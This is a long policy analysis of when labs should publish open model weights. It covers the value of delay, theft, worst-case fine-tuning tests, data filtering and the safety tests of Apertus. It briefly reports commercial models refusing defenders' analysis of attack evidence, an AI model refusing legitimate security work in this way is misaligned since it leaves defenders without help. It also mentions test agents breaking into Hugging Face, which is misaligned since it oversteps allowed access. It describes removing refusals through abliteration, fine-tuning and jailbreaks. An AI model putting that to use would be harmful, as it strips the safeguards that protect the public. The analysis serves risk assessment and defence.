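A lab that makes an irreversible choice early gives up what economists call quasi-option value, which OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the gain in expected benefit from being able to wait and learn. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that the usual comparison of costs and benefits goes wrong when a decision is permanent and better information is on the way. In the standard example, a government that preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but once it clears the forest, it can't reverse the decision if the forest turns out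 to have contained something valuable.

Applied to model weights, the argument has five premises:

1. A lab can release a model that it has withheld, but cannot withdraw one that it has released.
2. The model may turn out to be seriously harmful, and the lab can't yet tell.
3. If the lab waits, it will learn more before it has to choose.
4. Waiting prevents the harm, because attackers can't get the same help in another way.
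5. The expected harm that waiting prevents is greater than the benefit lost through the delay.

If all five are true, the lab should wait.

Suppose a released model brings a benefit of 10 a year for two years. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also causes harm H in the second year. If the lab waits a year, it learns whether the model is dangerous and releases it only if it is safe.

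release now = 20 − 0.05H

wait a year = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

Waiting is better when H is greater than 210, which is 21 times the yearly benefit. The table compares the choices for three levels of harm. The last row shows the comparison if the lab could recall a dangerous model after the first year, before it did any harm.

| Choice | H = 100 | H = 300 | H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 15 | 5 | −5 |
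| Wait a year, then release if safe | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now, with recall possible | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

At H = 500, an immediate release is worth −5, but it would be worth 19.5 if the lab could recall the weights. Irreversibility therefore lowers the value of an immediate release by 24.5. If the lab waits instead, it gets 9.5, which is 10 less than a recallable release would give. That difference is the benefit of the first year.

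In the middle column, where H = 300, releasing the model now does more good than harm on average, but waiting is worth nearly twice as much. A lab that compared only "release" and "never release" would publish the model. Releasing now is beneficial but worse than waiting whenever H is between 210 and 400, although the gap varies. A lab that wants to publish early therefore can't justify it just by showing that the expected benefits exceed the expected harms.

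The result depends heavily on the 5% chance of danger. If the chance were 1%, H would have to exceed 1,010 before waiting was better. For biological weapons, nobody knows the chance of danger or H well. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of keeping options open justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The same is probably true of models, so a lab would do better to spend its effort on estimating the danger than on refining the calculation.

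Delay can also do permanent harm, which the example leaves out. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. A withheld model might have helped defenders. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyse the evidence, but the models refused because it contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, as Commey recounts. If a comparable defender had no open model, some of the damage might be permanent, and the lab would have to subtract it from the 9.5.

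### Whether waiting reveals anything

Delay has value in this argument only because the lab learns while it waits. Fisher (1997) states in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that postponing a decision gains nothing without such learning. The example assumes that a year of waiting reveals every dangerous model, which is far too optimistic because current tests are so unreliable.

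Suppose instead that the lab discovers a dangerous model with probability d and releases the model if it finds nothing. A dangerous model that it misses causes the full harm in the second year. At H = 500:

wait a year = 10 × (1 − 0.05d) − 0.05 × (1 − d) × 500 = 24.5d − 15

Waiting is now better than never releasing only if the lab would catch at least 61% of dangerous models. If it would catch fewer, it should never release the weights. At H = 300, an immediate release is worth 5, so waiting is the best choice only if the lab would catch at least 69%. Otherwise, it should release the model immediately. So if the lab would catch too few dangerous models to justify waiting, whether it should release immediately or never depends on how bad the harm could be.

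How much a lab learns by delaying a release depends partly on what it does during the delay. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which happens as time passes, from learning by doing, which happens as people use a technology more widely. A lab that leaves the weights unused for a year gets only the first kind, such as better tests and experience with similar models elsewhere. Some dangers appear only in use, as people who favour release can fairly point out. But a lab can learn a great deal from use without publishing the weights, by running the model on its own servers for a growing number of people.

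Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that regulators limit how fast a developer may expand a technology, and adjust the limit as they learn more. They prove that, in their model, such a limit gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the developer knows. A lab could follow such a limit with a hosted model, but not after publishing the weights, because it would no longer control how many people used them.

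Waiting can also be worthwhile even if the lab learns nothing, as long as others use the time to prepare. Software companies can repair flaws, and firms that make DNA to order can start screening for dangerous sequences. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, a company that itself publishes open-weight models, argues that a model held back today can become less risky as defences improve. In the example, suppose a year of preparation reduced the harm from 500 to 100. Releasing the model in the second year would then be worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, even if the lab still did not know whether it was dangerous. This is better than releasing it now or never releasing it. Waiting for this reason helps only if somebody does the preparation, so the lab should be able to name who is preparing and what they will finish by the end of the year.

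### Theft, imitation and rival releases

Withholding the weights prevents less harm if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Call the share of the harm that would happen anyway r. Counting harm from every source:

release now = 20 − 0.05H

wait a year = 9.5 − 0.05rH

Waiting is better when (1 − r) × H is greater than 210. If H is 500, waiting is better only when r is below 58%. Another developer might release an equally capable model during the year, and attackers might steal the weights or imitate the model.

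As of December 2025, there were no confirmed public cases of anyone stealing a model's weights, according to Bengio and colleagues. This is only moderately reassuring, because successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet. The same report cites research indicating that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, and estimates that some necessary improvements, such as securing the hardware supply, would take years. A public lab could be an easier target than a company if it trains its models on a supercomputer that many universities share. But it may get help more easily from its government's intelligence services, which have classified information about threats that private developers usually lack.

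The risk of theft is still a poor reason to publish weights. A state that steals them may well keep them to itself, in which case they would not help the novices and small criminal groups that many of the thresholds are about. Publishing gives the weights to the state and to everyone else. A lab can also reduce the risk of theft by spending more on security.

Imitation usually works through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. In 2026, some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of closed American models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models*. Distillation weakens the argument that running a model on a server makes it safe. It is a much weaker objection to withholding a model completely, since an imitator needs the model's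 answers. An imitator of a hosted model may not reproduce its dangerous abilities if the lab's filters block the relevant answers, although other training could supply those abilities.

Commey combines all these routes into a single rate at which an attacker finds a substitute. His baseline uses illustrative assumptions, not measurements, and in it a well-resourced attacker takes about 1.05 years on average, which means a 61% chance of having a substitute within a year. If all the harm in the example came from such attackers, r would be 61% and waiting would be worth −5.8, slightly worse than releasing now at −5. If half of the harm came instead from less capable people who had no other way to get the model, r would fall to about 31% and waiting would be worth 1.8. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger when the main threat is a large number of amateurs than when it is a foreign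 state.

### What happens when models become outdated

Newer models soon overtake open models, so the most capable one available for download in January may be unremarkable by December. This might seem to make a permanent release matter less. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In tests during 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

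This reduces the value of waiting, because the lab may end up publishing a model that few people still want. Suppose the benefit in the second year is 2 instead of 10. Waiting is then worth 1.9 rather than 9.5. But the level of harm at which waiting becomes the better choice barely moves, from 210 to 202, because both choices lose the same second-year benefit when the model is safe. A lab that fears its model will become irrelevant therefore has a good reason to test faster, but hardly any reason to accept more danger.

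The effect on harm is larger. If attackers switch to a newer open model, the older one accounts for less of the damage in its second year, and H falls. If H is below about 200, immediate release is the better choice. Total danger may still have risen, because attackers now have a better model.

An outdated model keeps all its abilities, and whether these remain dangerous depends on the defences. In cybersecurity, defenders with newer models can find and patch many of the flaws that an older model would exploit, although hospitals and small firms are often slow to install the patches. Biology is more worrying because, if a model can guide a novice through growing a known pathogen, its instructions will work just as well in ten years. Only measures such as vaccines or the screening of DNA orders would make them less dangerous.

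## What a released model can be turned into

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train them further, so a lab that publishes one model also supplies the starting point for many others. Some of these will be better at Romansh or at summarising medical notes, and some will answer dangerous questions that the original refused. If the lab tests only the version it plans to publish, it may badly underestimate what attackers will be able to use.

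### Why testing the published version is not enough

Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. By then the model has learned most of what it knows, and the refusals mainly affect whether it shares that knowledge. Further training can remove the refusals fairly easily, and an attacker may not need the skill to do this, because sites such as Hugging Face already host thousands of models with their safeguards removed.

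Refusals can also make a capable model look harmless in tests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b questions about creating biological threats. The version meant for release scored zero because it declined to answer. After further training, the model scored above the roughly 20% that the researchers estimated for human experts.

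The right measure for an open-weight model is therefore its worst-case capability, the most dangerous ability that a skilled outsider could draw from the weights with further training and added tools. Testing the published version gives only a lower bound on this capability, and that bound may become less informative as models grow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) cites evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens with size.

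*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness. Many companies let customers fine-tune models on the company's servers, and researchers have used fine-tuning to weaken the safeguards of both the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2. Companies that sell fine-tuning therefore have good reason to measure worst-case capability too. The objection is a weaker reason to treat open and closed models alike, because a company that hosts the fine-tuned model keeps its usual controls and can inspect its customers' training data.

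### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the first large test of this kind before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues, all OpenAI employees, tested how dangerous the model could become in biology and cybersecurity if someone deliberately trained it for harm. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, because they thought the model was far from the High threshold there.

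The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on gpt-oss itself. The researchers simulated the attacker using OpenAI's own training system, which is probably better than what most attackers have.

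They first made a version of the model that almost never refused unsafe requests and did about as well as the original on general benchmarks. Then they trained the model further on biology, with access to a web browser, and compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three leading open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the closed model.

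| Biology test | What it covers | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | About equal to all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | Better by one point | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
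| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why experiments failed, using protocols that are not online | Worse | Better, by a statistically significant margin |

Zhang's figure of 1.2 points below o3 on practical know-how is probably for a version without all of this training. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It still scored below the human expert baseline of 54% at finding mistakes in protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill.

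The training made much less difference in cybersecurity. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag exercises for training and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on those than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. On five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

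The difference seems to have two causes. First, the original model never refused the cyber exercises, so removing refusals gained nothing there, whereas in biology it let the model answer many more questions. Second, most of the cyber failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent. A model with less of that training might improve more.

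According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used the study to answer two questions before release. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology or cyber, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The second was whether a release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

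The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune the rivals. But they may have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because they used fairly little training data and simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests (METR, 2025), even though OpenAI had rated it below High.

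METR reviewed the method before release under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI asked for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and adopted 9 of METR's 17. It at least partly addressed all six that METR considered urgent, for example by adding biology training data closer to the test where models were weakest. But it did not publish the scores that would have led it to rate the model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set these thresholds internally in advance, but did not disclose them or its reasoning. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but not whether its thresholds were sensible.

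CFG criticised the approach for relying on OpenAI's internal rules and on a standard of comparison that rises with every new open model. It also complained of a lack of outside oversight, which is a little unfair given METR's review, although METR had no say in the decision. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have since appeared. They confirm that OpenAI was right to test a version without refusals, and they don't undermine its conclusion, because the test allowed for them.

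### Tests of later open models

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. CFG notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. The clearest exception is Thinking Machines, which released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. Before the release, the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then reran its tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks. It reported that these versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, including FAR.AI, which tested it for weapons and hacking.

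This test was weaker than OpenAI's in at least one respect. Thinking Machines describes training its models to comply, but not training them to become better at biology or hacking. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also gives the conclusion without the scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the altered models came to the company's limits.

Government institutes now test some open models, with a focus on hacking. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that the safeguards on Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. CAISI and its British counterpart also tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% in tests of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks involving a well-defended part of the Chrome browser, while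 the best comparison models completed an average of 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Results like these come closer to worst-case capability in cyber than they would in biology, because the models' refusals barely affect the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a task, the British testers simply asked again. But they made no special effort to improve the models' performance, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says its figures probably slightly understate what the models can do.

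A public lab could probably afford the computing for a test like OpenAI's. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, a million dollars buys about 330,000 GPU-hours, around 3% of the more than 10 million that Apertus's developers or OpenEuroLLM received. It would be harder to find specialists who can design biology training data and others who can train a model to use tools well. There is also no agreed method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the rigorous estimation of worst-case behaviour as an unsolved problem.

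### Whether open models need lower thresholds

Tse and colleagues argue that a lab should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They wrote their framework for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the consultancy Concordia AI, and published it in November 2026. Z.AI makes some of the most capable open-weight models, so it is endorsing stricter limits on its own products. The framework uses the same red and yellow lines as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's and sorts models into three release zones. Tse and colleagues consider four factors in deciding where the lines should fall for open weights.

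A model's deployment environment is the setting in which people use it, including the tools, users, laws and oversight. A company that runs the model itself can keep this environment fairly uniform. Once the weights are public, the same model may run in a hospital, in a criminal's automated attack system or in a country with no relevant laws.

A threat source is anyone or anything that could cause the harm, including attackers, accidents and faults in the model. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors with means comparable to the developer's. These groups can help one another. For example, a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result, so an ordinary user only has to download it. This matters less for the largest models, which are difficult to run. Even when compressed, Inkling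 needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised processors. People can rent these processors, but many more people can run a smaller public model such as Apertus.

A model's enabling capability is its dangerous ability itself. Tse and colleagues want labs to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do with further training, rather than by how it behaves on release.

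Societal resilience is how well a society can prevent an attack or recover from it, for example by screening DNA orders or patching software quickly. Open models can improve it by giving defenders tools they can adapt and run themselves. But a public lab should be careful about judging resilience by its own country, because weights published in Switzerland also reach people who might attack hospitals elsewhere that have much weaker defences.

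A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together outweigh what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues treat this as an overall judgement and give no formula, so each lab must decide how far to lower its threshold. A lab that has already measured worst-case capability could easily count the same danger twice.

Suppose a lab is willing to accept five successful cyberattacks a year and expects 1,000 attempts. If it runs the model on its own server, filters and account bans stop 90% of them. The other 100 go ahead, so the lab can accept a model that makes 5% of those succeed. If it publishes the weights, all 1,000 go ahead and the most it can accept is 0.5%. The threshold is ten times lower, though the lab measures ability the same way in both cases. Lowering the threshold after a worst-case test doesn't count the same risk twice, because the test doesn't measure how many people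 can use the ability or whether anyone can stop them.

Suppose the model has a success rate of 0.2% as published and 0.4% after the lab's best attempt at harmful fine-tuning. The worst-case rate of 0.4% is below the 0.5% limit, so the lab can release the model. The lab could instead halve the limit to 0.25% to allow for fine-tuning and compare it with the published model's 0.2%, which would lead to the same decision. But if the lab compared the 0.4% with the halved limit, it would count fine-tuning twice and withhold a model that met its standard.

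| Reason for a lower threshold | Does a worst-case test already cover it? |
|---|---|
| People can remove the refusals | Yes |
| Further training can add dangerous ability | Yes, up to the skill and budget that the testers assumed |
| More people can use the model, and the lab can't stop them | No |
| Tools and training methods will improve after release | No |
| The testers may have missed something | No |

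Tse and colleagues avoid the mistake, on a close reading. They apply the lower threshold to a model's ability as released, and justify it by the wider range of settings and attackers. But they also tell labs to measure the worst case, and a lab that applied the lower threshold to that measurement would be too strict.

The argument for a lower threshold therefore still holds, but a lab with a good worst-case test doesn't need to lower it as much as a lab without one. The size of the reduction also depends on what protections a closed model would have had. Above OpenAI's High threshold, a closed model has special safeguards that an open one would lack, so the difference in exposure is large. Below it, OpenAI doesn't require those safeguards, and a closed model's main advantages are ordinary monitoring and the option to withdraw it, so the difference is probably smaller.

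### Filtering dangerous material out of training data

A public lab would be in a much better position if it had a durable safeguard, one that still works after other people modify the model. The most promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to add the missing knowledge, which is harder than removing a model's refusals.

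The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on the full dataset and the others on filtered versions.

Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and restored those that seemed harmless, which lowered the share removed in that phase to 5.0%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

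O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with harmless multiple-choice questions on related biology. A model could score 46% on the original set just by choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they discarded the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to biology.

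The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps (updates of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the alternative safeguards in the study.

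This is a large improvement on earlier methods but still a modest obstacle. The attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or around $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend 10,000 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues accept that more training steps would be cheap, and think good training data may be the real bottleneck. The harmless datasets and tests they used cost other researchers more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If so, filtering would stop many amateurs and small groups but not a state with its own biologists.

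Filtering also does little if someone supplies the missing information when they use the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the abstract of a biology paper along with each question, the models answered well. The researchers point out that a person who can find the paper could also read it without the model. An expert could, but a novice may need the paper explained, and a model with good general reasoning could do that. An additional safeguard made the models worse at using supplied information, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tried withstood further training and supplied information together.

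The models were also small and weak even for their size, so it is unclear whether the results apply to much larger ones. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found no clear difference in biology. The most likely explanation seems to be that the remaining biology text was still enough to learn from. A more capable model may also be able to work out some of what is missing, which Thinking Machines considers an open question.

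*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in research so far, filtering training data seems to work when it removes a whole area of science, and less well for a narrow topic within one. Filtering also does little against general tendencies such as offensive language, which don't depend on particular facts. It is probably more useful for biology than for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge, so a model that had never read about software flaws would not be much help in fixing them.

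A filter based on a list of English terms would miss the same material in Polish or Korean, which is a serious gap for a public lab training a model on as many languages as Apertus. Casper and colleagues name the many languages of internet text as one of the main obstacles to filtering at scale. The lab would need experts who could check the filter in at least the languages with a large scientific literature. Some material would still get through, and in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines asks for research on filters that can catch paraphrased or disguised text without discarding too much harmless science. It also asks whether filtering reduces uplift, since most of the evidence so far comes from question sets.

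### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Other methods are meant to make a finished model safer. Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. Tamper-resistant training aims to make a safeguard difficult to undo, ideally nearly as expensive as training a new model. Both would be convenient for a public lab because it could apply them after discovering a danger instead of having to predict it before training.

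*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training when outside researchers test them. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that very little further training, even on unrelated material, can bring it back. The leading tamper-resistant methods also sometimes damage the model's other abilities.

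A safeguard can easily be made to look more durable than it is, because it may defeat every attack its inventors tried and still fail against one they didn't. A lab that relies on a safeguard should therefore let independent experts attack it, with full access to the weights, before deciding on release. Even then, Casper and colleagues expect that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and they think researchers can only hope to make this sufficiently laborious.

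These methods may still be worth using alongside filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material. Circuit breaking made the filtered models more resistant to several kinds of attack and stopped them from using information supplied to them, as long as nobody had trained them further. Their attempt to teach a model false biology worked badly and often raised its score on the real questions.

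A newer idea is to train a model so that its dangerous knowledge is stored in a separate part, which the lab can leave out of the published version. This would suit a public lab, because approved researchers could use the complete model while everyone else downloaded the version without that part. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated this method only at small scale.

### The extra difficulty with fully open models

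A fully open release like that of Apertus gives an attacker the checkpoints, data and code as well as the weights, and each of these additions affects the safeguards differently.

Published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, are the most serious problem for safeguards that a lab adds late. Someone who uses a checkpoint from before the lab taught the model to refuse doesn't have to remove any refusals. Unlearning and tamper-resistant training have the same weakness, because an earlier checkpoint may still contain the dangerous knowledge, however well the finished model resists tampering. A lab that wants to depend on these methods would have to withhold the earlier checkpoints, which researchers value because they show how a model's abilities develop.

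Filtering the training data holds up better, because a model that was never trained on the dangerous material did not learn it at any stage. But the lab has to filter the data before training begins. If it discovers the danger only after training, it would have to retrain the model, which could use up much of its computing grant.

The published data and code can still help someone add the missing material back. A detailed description of the filter shows what the lab considered dangerous, and the training code shows how to continue training without damaging the model. OpenAI assumed that an attacker could do further training but could not repeat the original process. That assumption is weaker for a fully open model, because the lab has published its method and several checkpoints to start from. The computing power needed is still an obstacle to retraining the whole model, but it is much less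 of an obstacle to resuming from a late checkpoint.

This could matter because the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used far less text than the strictest filter removed. If the removed documents were of average length, that filter took out about 47 billion tokens. The attacks used about 300 million, or 0.6% as much. Much of the removed text was harmless, so an attacker who had all of it could not necessarily do 150 times more damage. But a lab can infer little from the models' resistance to a small amount of new material about what would happen if someone restored most of the original.

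O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the filtered-out data as a precaution. A public lab could do something similar without giving up much scientific openness. The model wasn't trained on the removed documents, so other researchers can reproduce it from the filtered dataset alone. They couldn't check whether the filter had removed too much or too little, but the lab could let approved researchers do that privately. Many of the documents will still be available in journals or on websites, but an attacker would have to find and sort them again, which would be a real obstacle if good data is the bottleneck.

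Full openness also has the advantage that outsiders can search the published dataset for dangerous material the filter missed and measure how well the filtering worked. Casper and colleagues complain that developers' documentation often leaves out how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to tell why one attempt succeeded and another failed. A public lab could help by reporting this information. But if someone finds a dangerous document in the data after release, the lab can correct only the next model, so it would be better to let outside experts search the dataset before publishing the weights.

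A worst-case test of a fully open model should therefore start from whichever published checkpoint is easiest to make dangerous, and should try to restore the removed material. This would be more expensive than OpenAI's test and would require the lab to handle the hazardous documents securely. If the model crossed the threshold only with the help of materials other than the finished weights, such as earlier checkpoints, the lab could withhold those materials and still publish the weights.

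## How public projects test their models today

Public labs publish far more about whether their models are rude, biased or easy to trick than about whether the models could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Apertus comes closest to a worst-case test. For version 1.5, released in July 2026, its developers tested copies of the model that no longer refused dangerous requests, and let three outside organisations examine it before release. But the developers' own weapons test left out the production of biological weapons, and they have not published scores from the outside tests.

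### The first version of Apertus

Most of the safety tests on the first version, from September 2025, were automatic. EPFL used four test sets in English. BBQ looks for social bias, ToxiGen checks whether a model can recognise subtly hateful text, and RealToxicityPrompts measures how often a model continues a text offensively. HarmBench contains harmful requests in eight categories, including biological weapons and cybercrime. The 70-billion-parameter model complied with 10% of HarmBench's direct requests, and with 36% when the testers added jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals).

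A fifth test set, LinguaSafe, covers twelve languages. The larger model did about equally well in all of them, with severity-weighted scores for requests about crime between 38 and 44 (lower is better). The languages include Serbian, Thai and Bengali but none of Switzerland's four official languages, so the test gives no direct evidence of how the model responds to the people most likely to use it.

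EPFL also checked whether Apertus had memorised its training data. The developers planted passages from old books in the data up to 128 times each, then gave the model the start of a passage and compared its continuation with the original. On average, the overlap was no greater than for passages the model had never seen. The model reproduced only 22 of 10,672 passages nearly word for word, all from famous works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which also appeared many times elsewhere in the data. This is good evidence that Apertus rarely copies long texts, but weaker evidence about personal data such as phone numbers, which are much shorter than the passages tested.

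The testers jailbroke Apertus and asked how to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons at home. It gave fragments of instructions that might convince a layperson but were no more useful than other easily available sources. The testers then described procedures that experts know to be dangerous and asked what would happen. Apertus gave general safety warnings but never identified that a procedure could produce a weapon. EPFL counted this as reassuring, and it does suggest that the model had little knowledge of weapons. However, the model also can't refuse to help with a dangerous procedure if it fails to identify the danger.

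The manual tests did not cover hacking. EPFL found no problem serious enough to delay the release.

### What changed in version 1.5

The process for the second version was much closer to a real release decision. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single danger can block a release if it is both likely and serious. The developers test every candidate by hand, and their safety and security lead then recommends whether to publish it. They ran these tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and chose Serbian because it has less training data and a different alphabet.

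The testers also examined "abliterated" copies, in which they had altered the model's internal processing so that it stopped refusing. These copies gave realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but Xu and colleagues report that none was complete enough to follow at home or added anything to what is on the web. This comparison measures uplift over a web search, but it is limited because the testers judged the written recipes. A novice in a laboratory may benefit more from a model that can explain why the last attempt failed.

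The more serious limitation is that the testers assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home. Such a person would lack the equipment to produce a biological weapon, so the testers left out biological weapons, along with nuclear ones. But OpenAI's High threshold covers anyone with a basic technical background, which would include a biology graduate with access to a university laboratory. The Swiss test does not show whether Apertus could help that person.

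Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, may have filled this gap. It received early access to test the model on all three kinds of weapon, but the developers have not published its findings separately. They do publish scores on WMDP, a set of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The smaller model answered 53.5% correctly and the larger 56.7%.

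These scores are weak evidence of real danger. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival test, points out that WMDP only measures whether a model can recall hazardous knowledge. A model may not even need recall to score fairly well, because O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could often guess the answers to WMDP's biology questions from the length of the answer choices.

The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested Apertus's hacking ability. It found that the model was of limited use to an attacker and did significantly worse than other common open-weight models. Apertus also failed too often to produce output in the exact format that automated attack software requires. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence ministry, assessed the model's overall risks.

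Further training can fix a weakness like formatting. The Swiss tests fall short of a worst-case test because the testers removed the model's refusals but do not report training it to be better at hacking or weapons work, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Apertus 1.5 also can't use tools while it reasons step by step, which would be a serious handicap in a long cyberattack. Xu and colleagues explain that its training data had no examples of the two together, although its conversation format allows it. A skilled outsider could supply such examples, but nobody has published a measurement of how much they would improve the model's hacking.

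The developers also published checkpoints from several stages of training, and the early ones refuse far less. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the smaller model refused 3.6% after its first round of instruction training and 81.5% at the end. Its WMDP score was almost the same at both points, so the early checkpoint is nearly as knowledgeable as the final one and probably answers much more readily.

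Users must accept a usage policy and share an email address and username to download the weights, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. The contact details help the developers announce new versions, but the licence allows anyone to pass the weights on, and the model's output is not filtered.

The developers published the weights on 24 July 2026. The same day, Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) promised a technical report with test results in the coming weeks. The report is from October, so the weights were public and could not be recalled for more than two months before outsiders could read its safety scores.

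### Other public models

EPFL also ran its automatic tests on other groups' models, so the results can be compared fairly. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that each model complied with. Teuken is a German public project, Salamandra is a Spanish one, ALLaM comes from Saudi Arabia's government AI agency, and the last two models are commercial.

| Model | Direct requests | With jailbreaks | All |
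|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 10.3 | 36.2 | 31.9 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | 5.3 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 9.7 | 25.1 | 22.5 |
| Salamandra 7B | 10.3 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| Teuken 7B | 53.3 | 43.7 | 45.3 |
| ALLaM 7B | 2.8 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7 | 41.6 | 38.8 |
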